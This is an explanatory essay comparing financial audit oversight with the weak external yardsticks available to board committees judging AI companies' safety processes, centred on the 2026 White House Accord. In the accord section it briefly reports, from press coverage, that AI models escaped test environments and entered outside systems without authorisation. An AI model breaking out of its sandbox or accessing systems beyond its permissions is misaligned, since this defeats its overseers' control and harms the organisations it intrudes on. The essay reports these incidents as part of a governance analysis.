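# The missing external yardsticks for judging whether AI companies' risk processes are adequate

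## What a board committee can and cannot judge for itself

In corporate oversight, an external yardstick is a set of outside supports that lets directors judge a part of the business they cannot inspect themselves. For financial reporting, these supports are published accounting rules, an independent auditor who checks the accounts against those rules, and a regulator that inspects the auditor. The companies building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have no settled equivalent for safety. Even so, six large technology companies promised in September 2026 to have independent board committees oversee the safety of their most capable models, and in December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. Directors will therefore soon receive reports on AI risk and will have to assess them.

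### The directors and what they see

A board of directors oversees a company on behalf of its shareholders. It appoints the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, while management (the chief executive and other senior executives) runs the business day to day. Many directors of a large company are independent, meaning that they do not work for it and have no other tie to it that could bias their judgement. Their independence also leaves them with less direct knowledge of the company. An independent director usually has another career or sits on other boards, attends perhaps six or eight meetings a year, and knows the company largely through papers that management writes.

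Boards delegate detailed work to committees of a few directors. The audit committee, which oversees the accounts, is the best established and has legal supports that an AI safety committee lacks.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its main document on severe risk is its safety framework, a published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated level of danger, called a capability threshold. The tests, called evaluations, measure what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Residual risk is the danger that remains once safeguards are in place. Safety frameworks became common after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced commitments that companies had made. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry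 in a database of AI policy documents, describes three outcomes that the companies are to reach.

A safety committee has a framework, some evaluation results and management's account of the residual risk. Whether the company did what its framework requires (conformity) is a separate question from whether doing so reduces the risk to an acceptable level (adequacy).

Suppose a company's framework requires extra safeguards before release for any model that scores above 60% on a test of laboratory virology. A new model scores 52%, so the company releases it with ordinary safeguards, and its records show that the right team ran the right test on the right day. But a patient user might be able to get far more out of the model than the testers did in two weeks, or a model that scores 45% might already be able to help an amateur do harm. A director can confirm from the records that the company followed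 its framework, but the records don't show where the threshold should have been.

### The parts of a yardstick

To get an outside judgment of whether a company's risk processes are adequate, a committee would need three things: written criteria to examine the company against, an examiner who does not depend on management, and a body that oversees the examiner. It would need the third because a committee that cannot check a model is no better able to check the competence of the people who say they have checked it.

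Outsiders can assess a developer in several ways, and company announcements tend to confuse the terms for them. For an external rating of the virology rule, a rating organisation would read the published framework, perhaps send the company a questionnaire, and give it a grade. In a third-party review, a research group might get access to the model before release, test it with its own methods and write up its findings. The group largely decides for itself what counts as good. An audit is stricter, because the auditor gathers evidence on whether the company met stated criteria and ends with a formal conclusion. A certification is a formal statement by an outside body that the company or the model meets a named standard. Licensing applies to the auditor rather than the developer, and means that a public authority gives a firm permission to perform audits and can withdraw it.

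### The argument

The case for thinking that safety committees lack something essential runs as follows.

1. A part-time committee cannot verify for itself the technical substance of a frontier developer's safety claims.
2. To judge whether the company's risk process is adequate, it must therefore rely on criteria from outside the company and on an independent opinion.
3. Financial reporting supplies both to an audit committee.
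4. AI safety does not, at present, supply either in a settled form.
5. So a safety committee can tell that a risk process exists, but not that it is adequate.

Premise 1 seems right, but more because directors lack time and access than because they lack expertise. A board can appoint someone who can read an evaluation report critically, and OpenAI's board did. In September 2024 the company announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. An expert chair asks better questions and is less likely to accept a poor answer. But verifying that a model cannot, even with effort, be made to help someone build a weapon takes weeks of experiments, with staff and computing power that a director does not have. Similarly, an accountant on an audit committee does not recount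 the company's inventory.

President Donald Trump made a broader version of the point when he told reporters that it is very hard for anyone to get into these models because they are so complex, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If that is so, outside examiners face the same difficulty as boards.

A committee might also rely on the company's own safety staff, an alternative that the "therefore" in premise 2 leaves out. These staff know the models better than any outsider will, but they work for management, which sets their budgets and usually decides what goes into the board papers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee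 needs what internal staff can tell it, but they are a poor source to rely on alone.

Premises 3 and 4 are matters of degree, and premise 3 in particular can mislead. Financial auditors also test conformity. A clean opinion means that a company's accounts follow the accounting rules, but the company may still go bankrupt. Conformity is informative in that setting because accountants, investors and regulators have argued for decades over what the rules should contain, so a company that follows them has met a considered standard of disclosure. The thresholds in a safety framework have no such history, and the developers mostly chose them for themselves.

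A developer's risk process may be perfectly adequate, but the committee has no good way of finding out. Directors who know nothing about machine learning can still establish whether the company released a model before the tests were complete, or moved a threshold shortly before a model would have crossed it. They can ask to hear from the head of safety with no executive in the room. They can also look up whether a problem from last spring is still open, and who decided to leave it. Failures of this sort are probably common enough that a committee that caught them would be worth having.

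### The White House Accord

Six companies have committed to an arrangement that relies heavily on such a committee. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the companies' leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump also signed an executive order that day to replace the official term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that the accord uses the new term to mean AI broadly, not a future machine that surpasses human beings.

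Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), so later documents list SpaceX in its place.

The signatories undertook to build four layers of controls and audits:

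- **Internal controls.** The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (roughly, whether they behave as their developers mean them to) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they are to keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal checking team.** It makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
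- **An external auditor or evaluator.** This outsider makes an independent assessment of the same controls.
- **An independent board committee.** It oversees the people running the controls, receives reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and sees to it that the company deals with what they find.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the clause on hacking with recent disclosures from three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

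In the third layer, an outsider assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). This tests whether they conform to the company's own intentions. An auditor could truthfully report that every control operates as intended at a company whose controls are far too weak. The committee in the fourth layer would then receive an accurate report and see every listed problem fixed, without learning anything about whether the controls were the right ones.

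The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is also loose enough that a company can meet the commitment with a third-party review that has no fixed criteria. The committee would have to notice the lack of criteria for itself.

The accord does not supply the rest of a yardstick either. Mascellino reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they would write the benchmarks for their own examination. According to Rugaber and colleagues, Trump suggested that about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise", which is a different job from inspecting auditors. Duball found no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text leaves open the possibility of putting the steps into law later, and Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start".

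The accord set no deadlines. These followed on 3 December 2026, after the companies had met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

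The order of these steps is awkward. A company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply, and the committee may review compliance with standards that are a few days old. Hiring the auditor early may give it time to learn the systems, but an auditor that has no standards to apply is also likely to end up helping to write them.

In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) argues that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped to design the controls it now examines. Desai's larger complaint is that the accord does not define who qualifies to make an assessment, what independence requires, or how an assessor should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Readers might also mistake a favourable report on a narrow set of controls for an endorsement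 of the whole system.

Desai has a commercial interest here, because Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and the remedies in the article (minimum qualifications for assessors, accreditation where appropriate, independent quality review) would tend to favour firms that already hold accreditations. The complaint still holds, because readers can check it against the wording of the third layer, where "independent" appears twice without any explanation of what it requires. But Desai is not a neutral source on whether accreditation like Schellman's would solve the problem.

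In 2023 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, which also came without criteria for judging compliance. To assess whether 16 of the companies had kept them, Wang, Huang and colleagues had to write their own detailed scoring rubric in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the commitments into 30 indicators and scored the companies on their public disclosures. A committee reviewing compliance with the 2026 accord will see more than the public does, but it too will first have to decide what counts as compliance.

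### The committees that exist

The four best-known developers among the signatories differ in how their boards oversee risk. OpenAI has a safety committee, led by Kolter, and when the company made it independent, it gave the committee power to delay a model's release until its concerns were resolved. Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta have traditionally assigned company-wide risk to their audit committees (Meta's is called the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee), so the same committee handles both model safety and financial reporting. The accord's fourth layer, as quoted in the press, requires an independent committee but not a new one, so a company could apparently give the work to its existing audit committee.

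Anthropic's distinctive safeguard is a body above the board that chooses directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Through a special class of shares, the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. Another special share gives the seven founders together 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. This makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq stock exchange rules, so it need not have a majority of independent directors, though it must still have an independent audit committee.

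In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the trust is much of a safeguard. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule it, and it looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. The filing does list AI safety among the trustees' areas of expertise, along with national security, public policy and social enterprise. But the trustees' power to choose directors doesn't help those directors judge whether an evaluation was any good.

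The filing also shows that a board's sources are not all checked to the same standard. A company that registers shares for sale must include annual accounts audited by an independent accounting firm. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic left out its third-quarter results because 26 days was too little time to bring full statements up to the standard of an S-1. Basu reports that the version of the prospectus that leaked in September also included a warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No securities rule requires an auditor's opinion on how well Anthropic manages those risks, or on the safety framework and evaluation reports that describe its efforts.

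The cover of the filing carries the standard notice that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate. The company and its directors remain responsible for its contents, and investors can sue directors over a materially misleading statement about model safety just as they can over one about revenue. Directors can rely on an auditor's opinion for the annual revenue figures.

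## How accounting standards, auditors and a regulator support the audit committee

The auditor's opinion is worth relying on because of the arrangements behind it. In the United States, legislators and accountants built them piece by piece, mostly after scandals. The newest, the regulator that inspects auditors, is now under political pressure.

### Who writes the rules

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private non-profit, has written US accounting rules since 1973. Accountants call these rules generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP. FASB publishes a draft of each new standard, takes comments from companies, auditors and investors, and then votes.

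FASB is a private body, so its standards get their legal force from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets. Congress gave the SEC authority over public companies' accounts, and the SEC recognises FASB's standards as authoritative. SEC rules presume that accounts which depart from GAAP are misleading, whatever the footnotes disclose.

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) cites FASB and its international counterpart as independent bodies that make a standard more than common industry practice. The difference matters in practice to a director because a finance chief who dislikes a rule can lobby FASB to change it, but cannot pick a different rule for this year's accounts.

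### The committee's powers

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave the audit committees of listed companies their present powers. Every member must be independent in a stricter sense than usual. Members may not accept consulting fees, advisory fees or any other pay from the company beyond what directors get for serving, and they may not be affiliates of the company. The company must also disclose whether the committee includes a financial expert, meaning someone who understands accounting principles and has experience of preparing, auditing or evaluating accounts. The act does not require an expert, but a company without one must explain why.

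The committee, not management, appoints the auditor, sets the fee and oversees the work, and the auditor reports to it directly. The company still pays the auditor, and experiments in other fields suggest that auditors report more favourably when the business they examine chooses and pays them. The act also bars the auditor from selling the company certain other services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. Congress was trying to remove from auditing the conflict that Desai fears in AI assurance, where a firm examines controls it helped to design.

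*Oversight in the AI Era*, a PwC memorandum by Parker, Berlin and Brown, calls oversight of the financial statements one of the audit committee's primary roles. Many audit committees also oversee cybersecurity and data privacy, and only 12% of S&P 500 companies have a separate risk committee. The legal supports, which are accounting standards, auditors and a regulator, cover only the accounts. A committee that handles both the accounts and model safety, as Meta's does, therefore lacks these supports for its work on model safety.

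### What the auditor tells the committee

The same act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of public companies. The PCAOB's *AS 1301* governs what an auditor must discuss with the audit committee. The auditor and the committee first agree on the terms of the work and record them in an engagement letter. The auditor then explains its plan and where it sees a significant risk of error, and must tell the committee if either changes.

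After finishing its work, the auditor reports to the audit committee on the company's main accounting policies, its critical estimates and any significant unusual transactions. It also reports disagreements with management and errors that management has declined to correct. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 16*, an earlier version of the same standard, adds the effect of accounting policies in areas that are controversial or lack authoritative guidance. The committee must hear all this before the auditor signs its report. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* points out that the auditor must also write to the committee at least once a year about the auditor's independence.

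About 63% of the audit committees that PCAOB staff interviewed had held extra discussions about how existing accounting or auditing standards applied to their company, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Shares Insights From Chats With Audit Committee Chairs*.

In the usual opinion, the auditor states that the accounts present the company's position and results fairly, in all material respects, in conformity with GAAP. The auditor gives "reasonable assurance" of this, which is a high level of assurance but not certainty. Auditors test samples and rely partly on documents the company supplies, so a competent audit can miss a careful fraud. The PCAOB rewrote the auditor's basic duties in a standard adopted in May 2024, as the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on General Responsibilities of the Auditor* (2024) records, but auditors must still obtain reasonable assurance. At larger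 companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on the internal controls over financial reporting.

### Materiality, with numbers

Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The US Supreme Court settled on roughly this test in 1976. The test sets no numerical threshold, but auditors need one to plan their work. Many start from 5% of pre-tax profit, though no rule requires it.

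Suppose a manufacturer reports a pre-tax profit of $200 million. Its auditor sets a threshold of $10 million and plans enough testing to have a good chance of finding errors that reach this size, alone or combined. The auditor finds that a warehouse miscount has overstated profit by $3 million, or 1.5%. It tells the audit committee, but it can still give a clean opinion if management doesn't correct the error. If the miscount had overstated profit by $14 million, or 7%, the auditor would ordinarily refuse a clean opinion until the company corrected the accounts. A public company would have little choice but to correct them, because the SEC does not accept a public company's accounts if the auditor says they depart from GAAP.

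The smaller error might still be material. In 1999 the SEC's staff warned companies and auditors against relying on 5% alone, and gave examples of small errors that matter, such as one that turns a loss into a profit or hides a missed forecast. If analysts had expected the manufacturer to earn $198 million, the $3 million error would have hidden the fact that the true figure, $197 million, fell short of their forecast.

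A material weakness is a flaw in the controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or detect a material error. Whether a flaw qualifies depends on the errors it could allow. If nobody at the manufacturer checks the counts in warehouses that hold $400 million of stock, a $3 million error may reveal a material weakness even though the error itself is immaterial. Management must disclose the weakness, and an auditor who gives an opinion on the controls must call them ineffective.

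AI safety has no counterpart to either idea. Nobody has settled how large an error in a safety evaluation must be before an examiner should refuse to sign off.

### How the rules treat uncertain estimates

Some of the most important figures that auditors check in a company's accounts are forecasts, so uncertainty alone need not rule out auditing AI risk. For example, a bank has to report its loans net of the losses it expects on them, even though nobody knows at the end of the year how many borrowers will fail to repay.

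A standard that FASB issued in 2016 requires the bank to estimate losses over the whole life of its loans, using past experience, current conditions and forecasts that it can support. For years too distant to forecast, it uses historical loss rates. The bank may choose among several techniques, but it may not use uncertainty as a reason to leave losses out. Suppose it holds $10 billion of loans and has usually lost 1.5% on similar ones. Because it expects unemployment to rise, it raises its estimate to 2% and sets aside $200 million instead of $150 million. It must then disclose how it made the estimate and what has changed since the year before, so that readers who think the forecast is too optimistic can adjust for it.

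The auditor can test the bank's data and assumptions, build a separate estimate for comparison, or check what happened to the loans between year-end and the date it signs its report. It also looks for bias, such as a set of assumptions that all raise profit. The auditor then concludes that $200 million is a reasonable figure, without certifying that it is the right one.

Uncertainty alone, then, does not rule out an audit. But loan losses are easier to audit than AI risks, because banks have decades of data on defaults and can compare each year's losses with their earlier estimates. There is no such record for checking an estimate of the chance that an AI model will help someone build a weapon.

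Even in accounting, a company can follow the prescribed method and still get an inadequate result, because the method itself can be bad. Under the earlier US rule, banks recorded a loss only once it was probable, and many entered the 2008 financial crisis with reserves that complied with the rule but were far too small. FASB took eight years to issue a replacement, which large banks began using in 2020.

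### Enron and the auditor nobody inspected

Enron, a Houston energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after it lowered the profits it had reported for previous years by nearly $600 million. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. Andersen had earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit.

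Materiality played a part in the failure. In the audit for 1997, Andersen proposed corrections of about $51 million, when Enron's net income for the year was $105 million. Enron declined to make them, but Andersen judged the errors immaterial and gave a clean opinion. Its chief executive, Joseph Berardino, later told Congress that the errors were less than 8% of "normalised" earnings, which left out unusual charges. A materiality convention that doesn't fix which earnings figure to use leaves room for auditors to choose one that makes errors look small, especially when the client is large.

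Enron had published rules to follow and an outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, to check that it followed them, but nobody independent checked the auditor. Audit firms policed themselves through peer review, in which the big firms examined one another. Deloitte had just reviewed Andersen and given it a clean report, which Andersen released a month after Enron's collapse. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had long since stopped auditing.

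### What the PCAOB does

Congress replaced peer review with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), and several proposals for AI auditing are modeled on it. The SEC appoints the board's five members and approves its budget and standards. Most of the board's money comes from fees on public companies.

A firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to audit a US public company, but registration is weak evidence of competence. CAalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026) reports that 863 of the 1,444 firms registered at the end of 2025 did no audits of the kinds the PCAOB oversees.

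The board's main work is inspecting audit firms. It inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if the firm audits fewer. Inspectors review parts of the files from some of the firm's audits, and the board publishes a report. Before publication, the firm sees a draft and has 30 days to challenge it. The board keeps criticisms of the firm's quality controls confidential unless the firm fails to address them within a year.

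The board can also fine firms and individuals, bar people from audit work and cancel a firm's registration. It has used these powers unevenly. According to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*, the board imposed $83.0 million in penalties in audit cases under Erica Williams, who chaired it from January 2022 to July 2025. That was 76% of all such penalties in its 23-year history.

### What the inspectors find

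The most widely used result is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the auditor signed without enough evidence to support the opinion. The accounts may still be right. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the audit industry's own body, counts one restatement among 312 audits that inspectors reviewed in 2025. The comparison between deficiencies and restatements is relevant, though the industry has an obvious interest in making it.

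*PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the latest rates. Inspectors inspected 143 firms and examined parts of 780 audits. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) together audit about 80% of the US stock market by value. Each is a global network, meaning a group of national firms that share a name.

| Audit firms | Deficiency rate, 2024 | Deficiency rate, 2025 |
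|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four, US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Six US firms in global networks, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms, inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

These figures don't measure the share of all audits that are deficient, because the board chooses which audits to inspect largely by risk, with some picked at random (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). The Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. The rate more than doubled and then fell by two thirds within five years, so either the quality of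 audits or the strictness of inspectors must have changed a lot.

The cause of the latest fall is disputed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's improved inspection results at 1 in 14,000, and suggests that a softer regulator may be the reason. During President Trump's second term, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB, though the Senate dropped the proposal. One law firm advised auditors that there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings. The four firms' reports all carried the same date a year earlier, but this time their dates were spread over nine weeks. The post treats this as a possible sign that the PCAOB removed findings when firms objected, but says this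 is speculation because the law keeps the process secret.

The calculation rules out luck, but not a change in which audits the inspectors chose. Small US firms with no political weight also improved, which is evidence against special favours for the Big Four but not against more lenient inspections overall. Preliminary findings reported by Thomson Reuters already pointed to better results at the six largest firms before the present chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026. However, the rate at non-US firms in the global networks rose slightly. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes a survey by the international forum of audit regulators in which the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose again in 2025. Jha quotes Logothetis saying in October that the board was still working out what had produced the American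 results. Some of the improvement is probably real, but it is hard to tell from outside how much.

The board is meanwhile changing how it works:

- It has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's clearance, and a strategy that runs to 2030 (Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).
- In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).
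- Logothetis wants inspectors to make use of audit firms' own internal assessments when they decide where to look, as Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports. This could let them inspect more audits.
- It has proposed to drop a rule under which the largest firms would have had to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

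The last two changes would have the overseer lean more on the firms it oversees.

Audit committees use the inspection reports. The PCAOB's *2024 Conversations With Audit Committee Chairs* lists them among the topics that chairs spent the most time discussing with their auditors, and according to CPA Practice Advisor, chairs found them particularly important when considering a change of firm. A committee that distrusts the recent figures can also ask its auditor whether the draft report contained findings that are missing from the final one. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post recommends this and notes that firms are free to answer.

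### Whether inspection made accounts more credible

Deficiency rates show what inspectors found, but not whether inspection did any good. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, looked for an effect in share prices. When a company reports a profit above or below what analysts expected, its share price moves, and it should move further if investors trust the number. The paper estimates a relation of this form:

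abnormal return = a + b × earnings surprise

The abnormal return is the share's movement over the three days around the announcement, after allowing for the market's movement. The surprise is the difference between actual earnings per share and the median forecast. The slope, b, is the earnings response coefficient. If b rises by a fifth, a surprise that used to move the price by 1% now moves it by 1.2%.

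The PCAOB began inspecting different audit firms at different times. It carried out limited inspections of the Big Four in 2003, began full annual inspections of the large firms in 2004, and phased in the small US firms over three years. Gipper and colleagues could therefore compare the change in b at companies whose auditors had come under inspection with the change at companies whose auditors had not. They compared clients of the large firms with foreign companies listed in the United States whose non-US auditors the board did not yet inspect, and clients of small firms with clients of other small firms at a different point in the rollout.

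The coefficient rose by almost 20% at companies with large auditors. It also rose significantly at clients of small auditors, and this result may be more convincing because few other provisions of Sarbanes-Oxley took effect on the same dates. The increase was not concentrated among Andersen's former clients, where a recovery from the scandal would have shown up most. It was stronger at companies exempt from the new audit of internal controls, so that audit is unlikely to be the cause.

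The finding is about what investors believed, and investors can be wrong. The method cannot separate the effect of inspections from that of the new auditing standards and penalties that came with them, and the paper does not weigh the benefits against the costs. Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz an adviser to it, although the board did not fund the work. Even so, the paper is good evidence that public oversight added something that peer review had not. The evidence comes from years when the board was gaining authority, so the finding may not hold for a weaker board.

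### Wirecard and Silicon Valley Bank

Germany had accounting standards, outside auditors and a public body to oversee them when the payments company Wirecard collapsed. EY had given Wirecard's accounts clean opinions for years. In June 2020 it refused to sign the 2019 accounts because €1.9 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold in trustee accounts in the Philippines could not be found. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later. The Financial Times reported that for more than three years EY had not asked a bank in Singapore to confirm money that Wirecard said it held there, although asking the bank is one of the most basic steps in an audit.

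Wirecard's directors had provided little protection, since its supervisory board set up an audit committee only in 2019. Later that year, after further articles in the Financial Times, the company hired KPMG to carry out a special investigation. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify much of the business. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

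Accounting standards, auditors and regulators can together miss a huge and fairly simple fraud, as they did at Wirecard. But once EY declined to sign the accounts, Wirecard had only days left, because its lenders could call in about €2 billion of loans if it failed to produce audited accounts. An AI developer whose auditor refuses to give a favourable report faces no comparable consequence under the White House Accord.

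Silicon Valley Bank collapsed without fraud on 10 March 2023, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. KPMG had signed a clean opinion on its parent company's accounts on 24 February. Those accounts disclosed the central problem. Bonds that the bank meant to hold until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than their carrying value, and its entire equity was about $16 billion. Accounting rules allowed the bank to carry the bonds at cost as long as it disclosed their market value.

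Auditors have only a narrow duty to look ahead. They must report any substantial doubt that a company can keep going for a year after the date of the accounts, and KPMG had expressed none. Beyond that, a clean opinion means only that the accounts describe the business fairly, not that it is sound or well run. Directors have to judge for themselves whether the business is taking too much risk, and at a bank, government supervisors judge this as well.

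The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be an auditor's opinion that the company had fairly described what its models can do, how it tested them and what risk remains. Such an opinion would help a safety committee a great deal, but the committee would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Asking an AI auditor to certify that a model is safe would demand more than financial auditors have ever provided.

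### Seventy years of construction

Congress first required public companies to publish audited accounts in the securities acts of 1933 and 1934. In 1938, McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, was found to have reported about $19 million of inventory and customer debts that did not exist. Its auditors had never physically checked the inventory, and the standards at the time did not require them to. The profession changed its standards within a year. The SEC recommended audit committees in 1940, but the New York Stock Exchange did not require them until 1978. Two earlier bodies set accounting standards before FASB took over in 1973, and full inspections of auditors began in 2004, about seventy years after the first securities act.

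Setting up the regulator took very little of that time. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley less than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy, and PCAOB inspectors were inspecting the Big Four the following year. They could start so soon because detailed rules already existed and the firms had decades of working papers to examine.

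## What the existing AI standards do and do not require

Accountants also give opinions on matters other than accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions or its computer security. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the international rules for this work in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). Before taking a job, an examiner must decide whether the criteria are good enough to support an opinion. Several existing documents could serve as criteria for AI safety, and this test is a reasonable way to check whether any of them are good enough.

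### When criteria can support an opinion

ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, defines each term. The invented virology rule, under which a model needs extra safeguards if it scores above 60% on a test, can illustrate these five terms.

- Relevant criteria help the report's readers make a decision. A virology score is relevant to a committee that worries about biological weapons, but the share of staff who have finished an ethics course mostly isn't.
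- Complete criteria leave out nothing that could change the conclusion. The virology rule applies only at release, so it is incomplete if thousands of employees use the model for months beforehand, or if a thief could copy it.
- Reliable criteria lead similarly qualified examiners to reasonably consistent results. If the rule doesn't fix how long the testers work or which tools the model may use, one team might report 52% and another 63%.
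- Neutral criteria do not bias the conclusion. A company that chose 60% after seeing its model score 52% would fail here.
- Understandable criteria do not allow significantly different readings. "Above 60%" is clear, but "meaningful help to a novice" may not be.

ICAEW also suggests a test for whether a rule is too vague. If two materially different accounts of the same facts could both be properly prepared under the rule, an examiner probably cannot use it alone. Management then has to write down how it interpreted the rule, and the examiner gives an opinion against both the rule and the interpretation. This makes an opinion possible, but the company under examination has then written part of the criteria.

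ICAEW points out that criteria unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, in which the examiner does less work and reports only whether anything they came across suggests a material error. If the client won't fix the criteria, the examiner cannot accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. An examiner who discovers the flaw partway through the work must consider resigning, and one who stays must give a qualified or adverse conclusion or decline to reach one.

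These rules bind accountants and anyone else who claims to follow them. They would not bind a research group that a signatory of the White House Accord hired as its "evaluator". An accounting firm bound by them could perhaps still accept the job in December 2026, before the company's internal standards exist, because the test concerns the criteria that the firm expects the company to apply. But the firm would need to have seen at least a draft of those standards.

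The list does not include strictness. If a developer required extra safeguards only for models that scored above 95% on a well-designed virology test, examiners could apply the rule consistently and everyone would understand it, but it might exempt a model that could help an amateur do serious harm. The US rule on loan losses had a similar weakness before 2008. A committee therefore has to check both whether an examiner could apply the criteria and whether they put any limit on residual risk.

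### Standards for managing risk

The best-known American candidate is the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST released several drafts for public comment, and use of the framework is voluntary. Its advice falls under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), and nobody officially certifies that companies follow it.

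The framework expressly leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is willing to bear. If catastrophic risks are present, it advises developers to stop until they can manage those risks sufficiently. But it does not define "sufficiently", so two developers could follow it in good faith and reach opposite decisions about the same model. By ICAEW's test, the framework is too vague to use alone.

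NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to a notice on the online edition, the White House told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These deletions have little to do with weapons or cyberattacks, but they show that an administration can order changes to the text, and an examiner would want more stable criteria. NIST's other recent work is no closer to what a safety committee needs. In April 2026 the agency released a concept note for a version of the framework aimed at operators of critical infrastructure, who use AI systems but mostly don't build frontier models.

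Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation governs its AI. The organisation must set its own criteria for acceptable risk, assess its risks and the effects of its systems on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. Management must approve any remaining risk.

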